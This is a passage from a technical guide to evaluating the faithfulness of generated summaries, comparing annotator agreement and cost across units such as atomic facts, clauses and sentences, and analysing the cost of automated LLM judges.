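The opposite approach is to keep related facts together. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify causal, temporal and other relations before splitting a sentence, and to keep them inside the claims. The model produced an average of 8.1 claims per text, compared with 22.9 for FActScore's method, and the final verdicts were more accurate. The training changed several things at once, so preserving relations may not be the reason accuracy improved. They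 also acknowledge that working sentence by sentence may miss relations that span several sentences.

For most faithfulness checks, it is enough to list the relations that the text states outright with words such as "because", "after" or "despite", and to read the whole text once for mistaken identities and events in the wrong order. In the council example, this means adding one fact to the list and reading four sentences once.

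## Do annotators agree more on smaller units?

A common argument for small units is that people agree more when they judge less text at a time. The main evidence is a 2023 experiment in which Krishna and colleagues had people score the same 120 long summaries both as whole texts and clause by clause.

### Two ways of scoring the same summaries

The summaries came from SQuALITY, a dataset of science fiction stories, and PubMed, a dataset of biomedical papers. People wrote some of the summaries, and language models wrote the rest. The models that summarized PubMed papers copied much of their text from the source, so for half of their summaries Krishna and colleagues blocked them from copying six words in a row.

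Three annotators scored each summary by each method. For whole-text scoring, they rated SQuALITY summaries from 1 to 100 and PubMed summaries from 0 to 5. For clause scoring, they marked each clause as supported by the source or not, and the score was the share marked supported. The next table gives the standard deviation of the three scores for each summary, averaged across summaries, on a 100-point scale. A lower figure means closer agreement.

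| Summaries | Whole-text ratings | Clause labels |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, copying blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether the closer agreement made the scores more useful. They repeatedly resampled three annotators for each summary, with replacement, and recalculated the correlation between human scores and automatic metrics. On PubMed, the 95% intervals for these correlations were 0.35 wide on average with whole-text ratings and 0.15 with clause labels. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

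Given the narrower intervals, the clause scores must have separated good summaries from bad ones more consistently. The spread between annotators in the table can't show this alone, because it would also be small if they gave every summary nearly the same score, which would make the scores useless. Squeezing scores into a narrower range does not change a correlation, so it can't explain the narrower intervals. However, the intervals reflect only differences between annotators, not the uncertainty from having just 120 summaries.

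### How much of the gain comes from averaging

A clause-based score averages many answers, which reduces random differences. The lower spread therefore does not show that a clause is easier to judge than a summary.

Suppose an annotator gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, at random. Each answer has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, and the average of n independent answers has a standard deviation of 0.3/√n. On a 100-point scale, this gives:

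| Questions per summary | Spread of the score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 4.7 |

The annotator is equally unreliable in every row. With 20 questions, the spread is 6.7 points, almost the same as the 6.8 on SQuALITY. Twenty is realistic because Krishna and colleagues count two or three units in a 24-word summary, which implies roughly 17 to 28 in summaries of the length they tested.

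All three annotators agreed on 82% of the SQuALITY clauses and 74% of the PubMed clauses. When one of the three disagrees with the others, the variance of their labels is 1/3. The average variance is then 0.18/3 = 0.06 for SQuALITY and 0.26/3 ≈ 0.087 for PubMed, which gives standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.29. Averaging over 20 independent clauses reduces these to 5.5 and 6.6 points, not far below the spreads in the experiment. The real spreads are probably larger because some annotators are consistently stricter than others, and averaging over clauses does not remove that difference.

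A single clause label thus varied by 24 to 29 points, more than a whole-text rating did. The comparison slightly disadvantages clause labels, because a yes-or-no answer can only be 0 or 100. But it suggests that the gain in agreement came from the number of judgments. When annotators judged 30% or fewer of the clauses in PubMed summaries, the clause-based scores varied more than the whole-text ratings.

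Averaging is still a legitimate way to get a stable score. Adding raters has a similar effect. If their differences are independent, the mean of three whole-text ratings would have a spread of 14.0/√3 ≈ 8.1 points, close to the 7.8 points for one person labelling clauses.

The two conditions also differed in more than the unit:

- **People:** Different annotators worked in each condition. For PubMed this was deliberate, to prevent the clause work from influencing the ratings.
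- **Screening:** The clause annotators had passed a test in which they had to find planted errors in summaries.
- **Help:** The clause annotators saw highlighted passages in the source, which may have led them to the same evidence.
- **Scale:** One step on the 0-to-5 scale equals 20 points. If two people give a 4 and the third gives a 5, the standard deviation is 11.5, about the average for PubMed.

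A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people from one pool to the two conditions and ask for yes-or-no answers in both. So far, the results support the claim that clause labels give steadier average scores, but not that people judge clauses more reliably.

### Agreement on a unit, on the total and with the source

The rate at which annotators agree depends on the size of the units they label, even when their opinions stay the same. Suppose two people read the council summary and differ only on whether "approved" is acceptable as a loose description of the vote. They agree on none of the labels if they judge the whole text, on two of three (67%) if they judge sentences, and on six of seven (86%) if they judge atomic facts. The smaller units usefully confine the dispute to one fact, but they don't resolve it.

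Annotators can agree on the total score while disagreeing about individual units. If one annotator rejects only "The council approved a site" and the other rejects only "The site covers ten acres", both give the summary 86%, although they disagree on two of the seven facts and only one of them has found the error.

Under the strict rule, using more units does not cancel out random mistakes. Suppose a faithful summary has 20 units, and two annotators each wrongly reject 10% of supported units at random. Each has only a 12% chance of accepting the whole summary (0.9²⁰). They agree on its strict score 79% of the time, but in nearly all of those cases both have wrongly failed it. The steadier scores that Krishna and colleagues found therefore come from averaging and do not carry over to strict scores.

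To test annotators against known answers, Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses by swapping names or adding negations, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Their annotators labelled 93% correctly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. When the annotators saw highlighted passages chosen by hand, kappa fell to 0.63 but accuracy was almost unchanged at 92%. These results cover only fairly plain errors, since a changed name is easier to notice than a recommendation misreported as a decision. Whole-text raters also did not take the same test.

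The choice of annotators made a much larger difference than the size of the unit. In a similar screening task, crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled 62% of clauses correctly, with a kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience labelled 90% of clauses correctly, with a kappa of 0.71.

Annotators can also agree because they make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who find strict checking demanding fall back on an overall impression of the text. Several people can easily share a mistaken impression, and a majority vote would then confirm the wrong label. Annotators also mislabel some atomic facts. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 from PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported, and found that three of the labels were wrong.

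Help from a language model raises the same concern, because annotators who see the same suggestion will tend to give the same answer, whether or not it is right. In UniSumEval, Lee and colleagues tested different kinds of help and measured agreement on sentences with Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.28 when annotators saw only highlighted source sentences, 0.55 when they also saw a model's verdict, and 0.63 when they saw its reasoning too.

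The annotators rejected 19% of the errors the model flagged, but they found an error in only 2.6% of the sentences where it had flagged none. Lee and colleagues point out that their crowd workers reached an alpha of 0.65 on meeting summaries, compared with 0.40 for the linguists who labelled TofuEval without a model's help, though higher agreement does not show that the crowd's labels were more accurate.

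### Why the published figures cannot be ranked

At first sight, published figures seem to favour atomic facts:

| Study | Unit | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Atomic fact | Share of identical labels, two people | 88–96% |
| Chiang and Lee | Atomic fact | Share of identical labels, two people | 74–85% |
| Krishna and colleagues | Clause | Fleiss' kappa, three people | 0.74 and 0.53 |
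| Lee and colleagues | Sentence | Krippendorff's alpha, three people | 0.60 |

The percentages in the first two rows include agreement that would happen by chance. Kappa removes it. If P is the observed share of agreement and C is the share expected by chance, then:

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

The same raw agreement can give very different values of kappa, depending on the share of facts that annotators label as supported. Suppose two people agree on 90% of labels. If each labels half the facts as supported, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8. If each labels 90% of the facts as supported, chance would produce 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²), and kappa is 0.44. Alpha works in a similar way.

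The published label shares make it possible to estimate chance-corrected agreement for both studies of atomic facts. The estimates assume that the texts with two annotators, about a tenth of each dataset, resembled the rest:

| Study and model | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, InstructGPT | 96% | 39% | 0.93 |
| Min and colleagues, ChatGPT | 90% | 45% | 0.82 |
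| Min and colleagues, PerplexityAI | 88% | 55% | 0.73 |
| Chiang and Lee, Tulu 2 13B | 85% | 71–72% | About 0.5 |
| Chiang and Lee, ChatGPT | 84% | 85% | About −0.1 |
| Chiang and Lee, Llama 2 13B | 74% | 64–66% | 0.2–0.3 |

The two ChatGPT rows are only six points apart in observed agreement, but their estimated kappas are far apart. In the first study, ChatGPT wrote from memory, and 58% of its facts were supported. In the second, it wrote from retrieved passages, and 92% were supported, so two people who each accepted 92% of the facts at random would agree about as often as the annotators did.

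These estimates do not prove that the annotators were guessing. Only ten ChatGPT paragraphs had two annotators, and kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all labels are the same. Lee and colleagues used a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, for a task with very uneven labels. But the estimates do show that a high percentage of agreement is weak evidence of reliability when most facts are supported, as they usually are in texts by current models.

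The tasks differed too. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain specific statements that people seldom dispute. Chiang and Lee used names that several people share, so their annotators first had to decide which person a fact was about.

Chance-corrected figures are easier to compare and show no clear advantage for smaller units. Lee and colleagues list 0.64 for the clauses that Krishna and colleagues used. For sentences, they list 0.63 in FRANK, 0.60 in UniSumEval and 0.40 in TofuEval. These figures are also weak evidence about the effect of the unit, because the sources, the annotators and the kinds of help the annotators received varied. Within UniSumEval, alpha ranged from 0.42 for medical papers to 0.78 for how-to articles and everyday conversations, even though the unit and the procedure stayed the same. It averaged 0.71 for the four kinds of short source and 0.49 for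 the five kinds of long source.

### Disagreement that no unit removes

Some disagreements come from the meaning of the text or the definition of support. Min and colleagues sorted the cases in which two annotators had labelled the same atomic fact differently:

| Reason for the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different interpretations of the information | 21% |
| Subjective statement | 21% |
| Mistake by an annotator | 21% |
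| Likely inference that Wikipedia does not state | 16% |
| Different standards of strictness | 11% |
| Inconsistency within Wikipedia | 5% |
| Two people with similar names | 5% |

Only about a fifth of the disagreements were mistakes. Min and colleagues attribute about 70% to facts whose support is debatable, such as the claim that the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer. He produced one music video but is not known as a producer, so the answer depends on what "producer" implies, and the claim is already too small to split usefully.

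Better instructions can settle some of these cases in advance. In their VeriGray benchmark, Ding and colleagues use the label "Out-Dependent" for sentences that need outside knowledge, such as the one about the golfer's green jacket. Annotators have to cite a reliable web page for that knowledge, so they no longer have to guess how much a typical reader knows. Of the benchmark's 2,044 sentences, 8% received this label, and the average share per model was about 9%.

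VeriGray has another label for sentences with several readings that lead to different verdicts, and annotators record the verdict for each reading. Fewer than 1% of sentences received this label. In one example, a summary says that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports the sentence if 2007 refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the move.

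Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, found ambiguity far more often. They had linguists examine 770 sentences from TofuEval's summaries of city council meetings, and 131 of them (17%) had a final label of ambiguous. Their definition is much wider than VeriGray's and includes unstated inferences, vague wording and missing context, whenever these allow opposing judgments of faithfulness. In one of their examples, from a news summary, the source says a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary says they "jumped in" and pulled him out.

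People also disagree about which sentences are ambiguous. The linguists' first labels had a kappa of about 0.40. Koupaee and colleagues report 0.73 after two experts reviewed the cases, but the experts had seen the first labels, so the higher figure does not measure independent agreement.

Koupaee and colleagues then compared the human faithfulness labels with those of an LLM judge. Leaving out the ambiguous sentences raised agreement (alpha) from 0.52 to 0.67. This shows that a judge's apparent error rate depends partly on cases where the human label is itself disputable. It does not show that ambiguity caused all the disagreement, because removing any group of difficult sentences would raise agreement somewhat.

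Splitting a sentence doesn't make "his parents jumped in" any less debatable, but it can hide the ambiguity about the factory. Whoever splits the factory sentence has to write either "The protests took place in 2007" or "The factory moved in 2007". Annotators then see only one of the two readings, so they may agree completely even though the original sentence is still ambiguous.

Evaluators need to record disputed cases separately and decide how to count them before calculating a score. In VeriGray, about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were unfaithful, and another 15% either needed outside knowledge or were ambiguous. GPT-5's error rate is about 6% if the second group counts as faithful and about 21% if it counts as unfaithful.

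## What human annotation costs and how to spend a budget

To check a text by hand, an annotator reads the source, someone divides the text into units, and the annotator judges each unit. Smaller units add to the work of dividing and judging but barely change the reading, because an annotator has to know what the source contains even to give the whole text a single label.

Krishna and colleagues suggested that their whole-text raters spend 15 minutes reading a biomedical paper, five minutes on each of three summaries of it, and five minutes comparing the ratings. Reading the paper takes 15 of the 35 minutes, even though three summaries share it. The raters earned $20 an hour, so each summary cost about $3.90 per rater. A rater who read the paper for only one summary would need 20 minutes, at a cost of about $6.70.

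Preparing the units costs almost nothing when software splits a text into sentences or a language model lists the facts, but it becomes expensive when people write or revise the list. Recruiting and training annotators also costs money, whatever the unit. Min and colleagues, for example, gave every worker a two-hour qualification test.

### Published prices

Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography in 2023. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 facts, depending on the model that wrote them, so each fact cost about 12 cents. A year later, Chiang and Lee paid $2 for a paragraph of 21 facts, or about 10 cents per fact.

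Sentence labels do not look much cheaper. For *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) hired crowd workers to check each summary sentence for factual errors and match the sentences to a list of key facts. This cost over $750 for 420 summaries, or about $1.80 each. They also report that UniSumEval, whose annotation format they followed, cost over $30,000 for 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each. Part of this eightfold gap may be because Song and colleagues reused UniSumEval's key facts instead of paying for new ones.

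*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used three professional annotators to check claims from chatbot answers against Japanese web pages, at about $7.50 per claim. This is both the most recent price and the highest. The answers averaged 11.3 claims, so checking a whole answer cost about $85.

| Study | What the price covers | Price | People per label | Who prepared the units |
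|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Biography of 26–41 facts | $4 | Usually one | A model, with human revision |
| Chiang and Lee | Paragraph of 21 facts | $2 | Usually one | A model |
| Song and colleagues | Summary, for two tasks | $1.80 | Three | Key facts reused from UniSumEval |
| Niwa and colleagues | One claim | $7.50 | Three | A model |

These prices are weak evidence of which unit is cheapest, because the studies paid for different work. Song and colleagues had three people do each of two tasks, so one person's work on one task cost about 30 cents per summary. Chiang and Lee gave annotators the relevant Wikipedia pages, while Min and colleagues had theirs check facts against all of English Wikipedia.

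Wages also differ. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) reports a wage of $7.50 an hour for crowd workers. The rate was $15 to $20 for *VeriTrail*, $15 to $25 for Min and colleagues, and $24 to $40 for Chiang and Lee. At these rates, a 40-second judgment costs 8 to 44 cents.

Converting the prices into time removes the effect of wages. Min and colleagues' $4 paid for 10 to 16 minutes of work, or roughly 17 to 28 seconds per fact. Chiang and Lee's annotators needed three to five minutes per paragraph, or 9 to 14 seconds per fact. That is very fast, given that they also had to work out how many people the paragraph described.

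Looking for evidence probably accounts for much of Niwa and colleagues' higher price. Each claim came with an average of 9.4 candidate web pages, and annotators used only 667 of the 10,011 different pages as evidence. Faithfulness checking needs no web search, so it may cost less. Either way, human labels cost far more than automated ones. *MUCH* (2025) puts the total cost of labelling its claims with two GPT models at roughly $50.

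### The first labels take longest

In their test with planted errors, Krishna and colleagues also timed the annotators. The science fiction stories averaged about 5,200 words, and some annotators saw highlighted passages that software or the researchers had chosen as possible evidence. The times below are medians per clause:

| Highlighted passages | First five clauses | All clauses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
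| None | 115.6 s | 41.4 s | 93% |
| Chosen by software | 84.6 s | 48.2 s | 92% |
| Chosen by hand | 60.4 s | 40.4 s | 92% |

Without highlights, the first five clauses took almost three times as long as the overall median. Krishna and colleagues' explanation is that annotators find evidence faster once they know the story. The extra time on the first five clauses totals about six minutes (5 × 74.2 seconds), while reading the whole story at 250 words a minute would take 21 minutes. Annotators may have skimmed, or they may have paused for a long time before the first answer, which the medians would not show.

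The highlights saved time at the start but had almost no effect overall. The software was also unreliable. In a separate test, its top three suggestions included the best supporting sentence for only 61% of clauses. In a questionnaire, annotators said that highlights helped least when a clause was wrong, because they still had to search the rest of the source before rejecting it. Almost all of them thought they had to read the whole document.

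A later experiment seems to contradict this. In *Where Did That Come From?*, Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) linked summary sentences to source sentences using what they call *error-tolerant attribution*. Ordinary attribution links a statement only to evidence that supports it. The error-tolerant version also links an unsupported statement to whatever helps expose the error, such as a contradiction, a near match or the place where the information should have appeared. For instance, if a summary says the mayor announced a climate initiative, the link might lead to a source sentence in which the prime minister announces it.

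Four research students checked 76 sentences from summaries of interviews and council meetings, with and without human-made links. The links cut the time per sentence by 30%, from 108 to 76 seconds, and balanced accuracy rose from 78% to 82%. Ernst and colleagues suggest that their links helped when the earlier highlights had not because the links were better. But Krishna and colleagues' hand-picked passages did not save time overall either.

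Summary length is a better explanation. Ernst and colleagues' summaries averaged 2.5 sentences, so their annotators never got past the slow early stage. In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, highlights also helped at that stage, cutting the time for the first five clauses by 27% when software chose them and by 48% when people did. Both results fit the view that links save time only until the annotator knows the source.

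The 30% saving also excludes the time spent making the links. At 32 seconds per sentence, the saving is about 80 seconds per summary, and linking a summary by hand to a source of around 950 words could easily take longer. The people who made the links also saw an explanation of each known error, which an evaluator checking new text would not have. When Gemini 2.0 made the links, annotators still saved 28% of their time, but their accuracy was 68%, compared with 77% without links. That test covered only 14 documents and two annotators, so the drop is uncertain, but it is a reason not to rely on model-made links for speed alone.

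Showing annotators less of the source also saves reading time, but it has a similar risk. For *VeriTrail*, annotators saw only the nine or ten articles associated with each claim. Some claims needed evidence from other articles, and the researchers had to replace the annotators' labels with their own.

### Judging only some of the units

An evaluator can also save time by judging a random sample of the units in each text. Krishna and colleagues tested this by discarding some of the clause labels they had collected and recalculating the scores. With half the labels, the ranking of summaries correlated with the ranking from all the labels at a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. The spread between annotators' scores rose by 30% to 40%.

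Sampling theory predicts an increase of about this size, because averaging half as many independent answers multiplies the spread by √2, or raises it by 41%. Krishna and colleagues gave each of three annotators a different random sample of the summary. This worked better than giving all three the same sample, probably because different samples cover more of the summary.

Halving the labels does not halve the cost, however, because the annotator still has to read the source. Suppose a summary has 20 units that each take 40 seconds to judge, and the source takes 20 minutes to read. Reading the source and judging every unit takes 2,000 seconds. Judging half the units reduces that to 1,600, a saving of only 20%. If the source takes 96 seconds to read, the saving is 45%.

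### How many facts to judge in each text

The best sample size depends on how the cost of reading compares with the cost of a judgment. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview people in many villages. Travel is expensive, so it makes sense to interview several people in each village, but each further interview adds less information because neighbours tend to resemble each other.

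For faithfulness, let c₁ be the time needed to read a source, c₂ the time needed to judge one fact, and r the correlation between labels in the same text. If errors are scattered at random across texts, r is 0. If every text is either entirely right or entirely wrong, r is 1. An evaluator who judges m facts in each of n texts has nm labels, but for estimating the average share of supported facts, they are worth only this many independent ones:

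effective judgments = nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The work takes n(c₁ + mc₂) seconds, so a budget of T seconds pays for n = T / (c₁ + mc₂) texts. The variance of the estimated average is inversely proportional to the number of effective judgments. Substituting for n, it is proportional to:

(c₁ + mc₂)(1 + (m − 1)r) / m = c₁(1 − r)/m + c₂rm + c₁r + c₂(1 − r)

Only the first two terms on the right depend on m. The first shrinks as m grows and the second increases, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives the best number of facts per text:

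m = √((c₁/c₂) × (1 − r)/r)

As an illustration, take a 5,000-word source that takes 1,200 seconds to read, 40 seconds per fact, and r = 0.2. Then m = √(30 × 4) ≈ 11. For a 400-word source, which takes 96 seconds at the same reading speed, m = √(2.4 × 4) ≈ 3. The next table shows what ten hours of work would buy:

| Facts judged per text | Long source: texts | Long source: judgments | Long source: effective judgments | Short source: effective judgments |
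|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 82 | 58 | 357 |
| 6 | 25 | 150 | 75 | 321 |
| 11 | 22 | 241 | 80 | 246 |
| 20 | 18 | 360 | 75 | 167 |
| 40 | 13 | 514 | 58 | 96 |

With the long source, judging 40 facts per text produces six times as many labels as judging three on the same budget, but the estimate is no more precise. Any number from 6 to 20 gives at least 93% of the maximum information, so the exact choice in that range matters little. If 90% of all facts are supported, the standard error of the average is 3.3 percentage points with 11 facts per text and 3.9 with 3 or 40. With the short source, judging too many facts reduces precision much more.

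All three inputs are illustrative. The 40 seconds is close to the median that Krishna and colleagues measured, but the reading time assumes annotators read the whole source at 250 words a minute, and r = 0.2 is a guess. With the long source, the best number is 24 if r is 0.05 and 5 if r is 0.5. If getting to know the source takes only the six extra minutes implied by Krishna and colleagues' timings, the best number falls from 11 to 6. A pilot in which annotators judge every fact in a few dozen texts would give a rough estimate of r.

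If people have to list all the facts before anyone can draw a sample, the time they spend also counts toward c₁, which makes it worth judging more facts per text. If a text has fewer facts than the number the formula gives, the annotator should judge them all. This would happen with the seven-fact council summary if its source were long.

### More texts or more annotators

For comparing systems, it is usually better to pay for labels on more texts than to pay several people to label the same text, as studies often do. In *Holistic Evaluation of Text Summarization*, Steen simulated studies based on human ratings of summaries. For the same number of ratings, giving each annotator different documents was always better at detecting differences between systems than collecting several ratings per summary. A system does better on some documents than on others, and rating the same summary again doesn't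 measure that variation.

Steen's ratings were for coherence and repetition, but the argument is at least as strong for faithfulness because a second annotator must read the source too. In the long-source example, a second opinion on 11 facts takes 1,640 seconds, the same as judging 11 facts in a new text. Min and colleagues, like Chiang and Lee, had two people label only a tenth of their texts, which gives a rough measure of agreement with little extra work. Several labels per fact make more sense for a benchmark like Niwa and colleagues', where later researchers will treat every label as correct.

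Whatever the design, the statistical test has to account for labels that share a text or an annotator. Steen simulated a study in which three annotators rated summaries of the same 100 documents by systems of equal quality. When every rating was treated as independent, about 40% of tests showed a significant difference, instead of the intended 5%. In the budget example, treating 241 judgments as independent when they carry only as much information as 80 independent ones would make the standard error 1.7 times too small.

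An evaluator comparing several models can save reading time by having them all summarize the same sources. Min and colleagues put three biographies of the same person in each task for this reason. With the long-source figures and ten hours in total for three models, separate sources would give about 27 effective judgments per model. With shared sources, the reading time per summary drops to 400 seconds, the best number of facts falls to about six, and each model gets about 56 effective judgments. Shared sources also make the comparison fairer, since no model gets an easier set of documents.

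### When larger units save money

The saving from larger units depends on how long the source is. Consider a summary with 30 facts in ten sentences. Assume that a whole-text rating takes five minutes, as in Krishna and colleagues' instructions, and that a sentence takes 60 seconds and a fact 40. With reading included, the total times are:

| Unit | 5,000-word source | 400-word source |
|---|---|---|
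| Whole text | 25 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Ten sentences | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| All 30 facts | 40 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Sample of 11 facts | 27 minutes | 9 minutes |

A whole-text rating takes 69% less time than judging every fact when the source is short, but only 38% less when it is long. Researchers complain about the cost of annotation most often when they evaluate long documents, but the smaller time saving makes cost a weaker reason to use whole-text ratings there. With a long source, judging a sample of 11 facts takes only two minutes more than a whole-text rating, and it also shows which of the sampled facts are wrong.

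Larger units are better value when the source is short, the generated text is long, and the evaluator wants only an average score for each system. A whole-text rating is less precise, but the precision of the average also depends on how many texts the budget covers. Krishna and colleagues found an average spread between annotators of 14.0 points for whole-text ratings and 7.8 for clause labels. If the true scores of different texts have a standard deviation of 15 points, the variance per text is 15² + 14.0² = 421 for whole-text ratings and 15² + 7.8² = 286 for clause labels, so whole-text rating needs 1.47 times as many texts for the same precision.

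With the times in the table, it would still take 55% less time than judging every fact when sources are short, and 8% less when they are long. This assumes both methods measure the same thing, which is doubtful if raters overlook or forgive small errors.

Part of the saving comes from checking less carefully. Five minutes for 30 facts leaves ten seconds per fact, which is too short to find the evidence for each one. A careful strict label still requires checking every fact, so a larger unit saves only the time needed to list the facts and record separate answers. The sentence times in the table may also be too low, since Ernst and colleagues' annotators took 108 seconds per sentence without links, including time spent getting to know the source.

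### Why sampling fails for rare errors

A random sample can estimate the share of supported facts, but it cannot show that a particular text is free of errors. If a text has one unsupported fact, an annotator who judges a random half of the facts will miss it half the time, and one who judges 11 facts out of 30 will miss it 63% of the time.

Strict scores have the same problem. If 1% of facts are wrong, independently of each other, 26% of 30-fact texts contain an error. An annotator who judges 15 facts in each text will find an error in only 14% of the texts. A statistician could correct the overall rate, but could not identify which apparently clean texts contain errors.

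Krishna and colleagues warned in 2023 that partial annotation might not work well for summaries with very few errors. They considered this a minor concern because systems at the time made many errors. It matters more now for a model such as GPT-5, whose sentences are unfaithful only about 6% of the time by VeriGray's labels.

As errors become rarer, finding each one costs more. At 12 cents per fact, finding an error costs an average of $1.20 if 10% of facts are wrong and $12 if 1% are. At Niwa and colleagues' price of $7.50, the figures are $75 and $750.

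Comparing two models also takes more annotation when both are good. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 10% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 200 independent judgments per model. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. Given the long-source figures and 11 facts per text, the first comparison takes about 24 hours of work per model and the second nearly 290.

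Annotators can find more errors in the same time if they concentrate on the facts most likely to be wrong. Many of the errors that people missed in TofuEval and MSumBench involved numbers, conditions or the difference between a proposal and a decision. Idioms, irony and other non-literal language in the source are another warning sign. When Ernst and colleagues reviewed 84 summary sentences, they found such language in 25% of the source passages linked to unfaithful sentences, compared with 9% for faithful sentences.

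Suppose 10 of a text's 30 facts involve such risks. An annotator could judge all 10 and a random quarter of the other 20, for a total of 15. If the text has a single error, with an 80% chance of being among the risky facts, the annotator would judge the fact containing it 85% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25), compared with 50% if the 15 facts were chosen at random from all 30. To keep the average score unbiased, each of the five randomly chosen facts must count four times, because it also represents three unchecked facts.

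## Automated judges: what decomposition costs and what it buys

A person needs to read the source only once to check 30 facts, but a language model that checks them in 30 separate calls has to process the source 30 times. Splitting a text into facts therefore raises the cost of automated checking by a larger factor than it raises the cost of human checking, although automated checking is usually still much cheaper.

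### How the number of calls grows

Suppose a source has 6,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and developers charge for. The instructions add 500 tokens, and the summary has 600 tokens in ten sentences, with 30 facts. If the judge checks u units in separate calls, then:

input tokens = u × (6,000 + 500) + 600

| What the judge checks | Calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The whole summary | 1 | 7,100 |
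| Each sentence separately | 10 | 65,600 |
| Each fact separately | 30 | 195,600 |
| Each fact separately, with only 2,000 tokens of the source | 30 | 75,600 |
| All 30 facts together | 1 | 7,100 |

These totals leave out the calls that split the summary and everything the judge writes.

A factuality checker also has to search for evidence. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts the steps that VeriScore takes for an average response of 14 sentences and 23 claims. VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, runs 23 searches, and makes 23 more model calls to check the claims against the search results. These 60 steps take about 100 seconds. A faithfulness checker already has the source, so the same method would need only the 37 model calls.

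SAFE, a 2024 system that checks facts with Google Search, takes many more steps. For each fact, it rewrites the fact to stand alone, checks its relevance, writes five search queries, runs five searches and gives a verdict. That makes 13 steps per fact, or 390 for a response with 30 facts. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) blame overcomplicated pipelines of this kind for slow evaluation.

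Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared SAFE with FActScore and their own method, BAFE. BAFE first compares each fact with a Wikipedia page. Only if the page does not support the fact does it rewrite the fact and run a single Google search. Three people labelled 786 facts from biographies, and their majority vote served as the correct answer:

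| Method | Cost per response | Time per response | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | $0.021 | 0.67 minutes | 70.0% |
| SAFE | $0.493 | 28.7 minutes | 84.5% |
| BAFE | $0.067 | 7.2 minutes | 89.3% |

SAFE's time of 28.7 minutes is for running the steps one after another. Running them in parallel would save time but not money. FActScore's agreement was low mainly because it consulted one Wikipedia page, while the annotators could use the whole internet. A faithfulness checker has all the evidence it needs, so FActScore's two cents is the better guide to what such a checker would cost, and the 70% agreement is little guide to how accurate it would be. Min and colleagues paid people $4 per biography, about eight times SAFE's price and 190 times FActScore's, though the biographies were not the same.

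Repeating the instructions can account for much of the expense. *VERISCORE* (2024) estimated that the fixed wording of two of SAFE's prompts cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, before any claim was filled in. At that rate, the wording alone would cost 49 cents for 29 claims, as much as Zhao and colleagues later paid for a complete check. The difference is probably due to cheaper models, so published prices are a poor guide to current ones. The number of calls is a better basis for comparing methods.

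### Ways to make fewer or smaller calls

Automated judging costs less when the judge sees only part of the source. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for long research reports, divides each document into passages of about 1,000 tokens and gives the judge the two most relevant, with claims in batches of 20. According to *DEER*, selecting passages can cut token costs by more than 80% without lowering accuracy. The risk of error is greatest for unsupported facts, because the judge cannot tell from two passages whether the rest of the document contains the evidence.

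A cheaper model can also handle the easy cases. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) starts with an entailment model, a small model trained to classify whether one text follows from another. If its confidence that a passage supports the claim is above 99%, the claim passes. An LLM judge checks the rest. If the small model accepts 70% of 30 claims, the judge checks only nine. However, the judge doesn't recheck accepted claims, so it can't correct any that the small model wrongly accepted.

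*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* uses a large model only once, to list the claims. An entailment model with 435 million parameters then compares each claim with up to 31 overlapping pieces of the source. Checking 30 claims could take 930 comparisons, but each needs far less compute than a call to a large model. The paper gives no running times.

Rajendhran and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to list and label all the claims in one call. Their method, VeriFastScore, also searches once per sentence instead of once per claim. It is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, and its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single responses and 0.94 for whole models.

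The labels for individual claims matched less well. Of VeriScore's claims, VeriFastScore gave 66% the same label and 17.6% a different one, and it left out 15%. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so VeriFastScore is better suited to comparing models than to finding the error in a particular text. GPT-4o, prompted with examples to do the same job in one call, missed 71% of the claims.

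Newer models split long texts more reliably, though not equally well. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, had models list the facts in answers about videos and scored each list by its word overlap with one that people had written or revised. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 81.8 to 80.1 when it split whole answers at once instead of sentence by sentence, and GPT-5.2's fell from 81.2 to 73.3.

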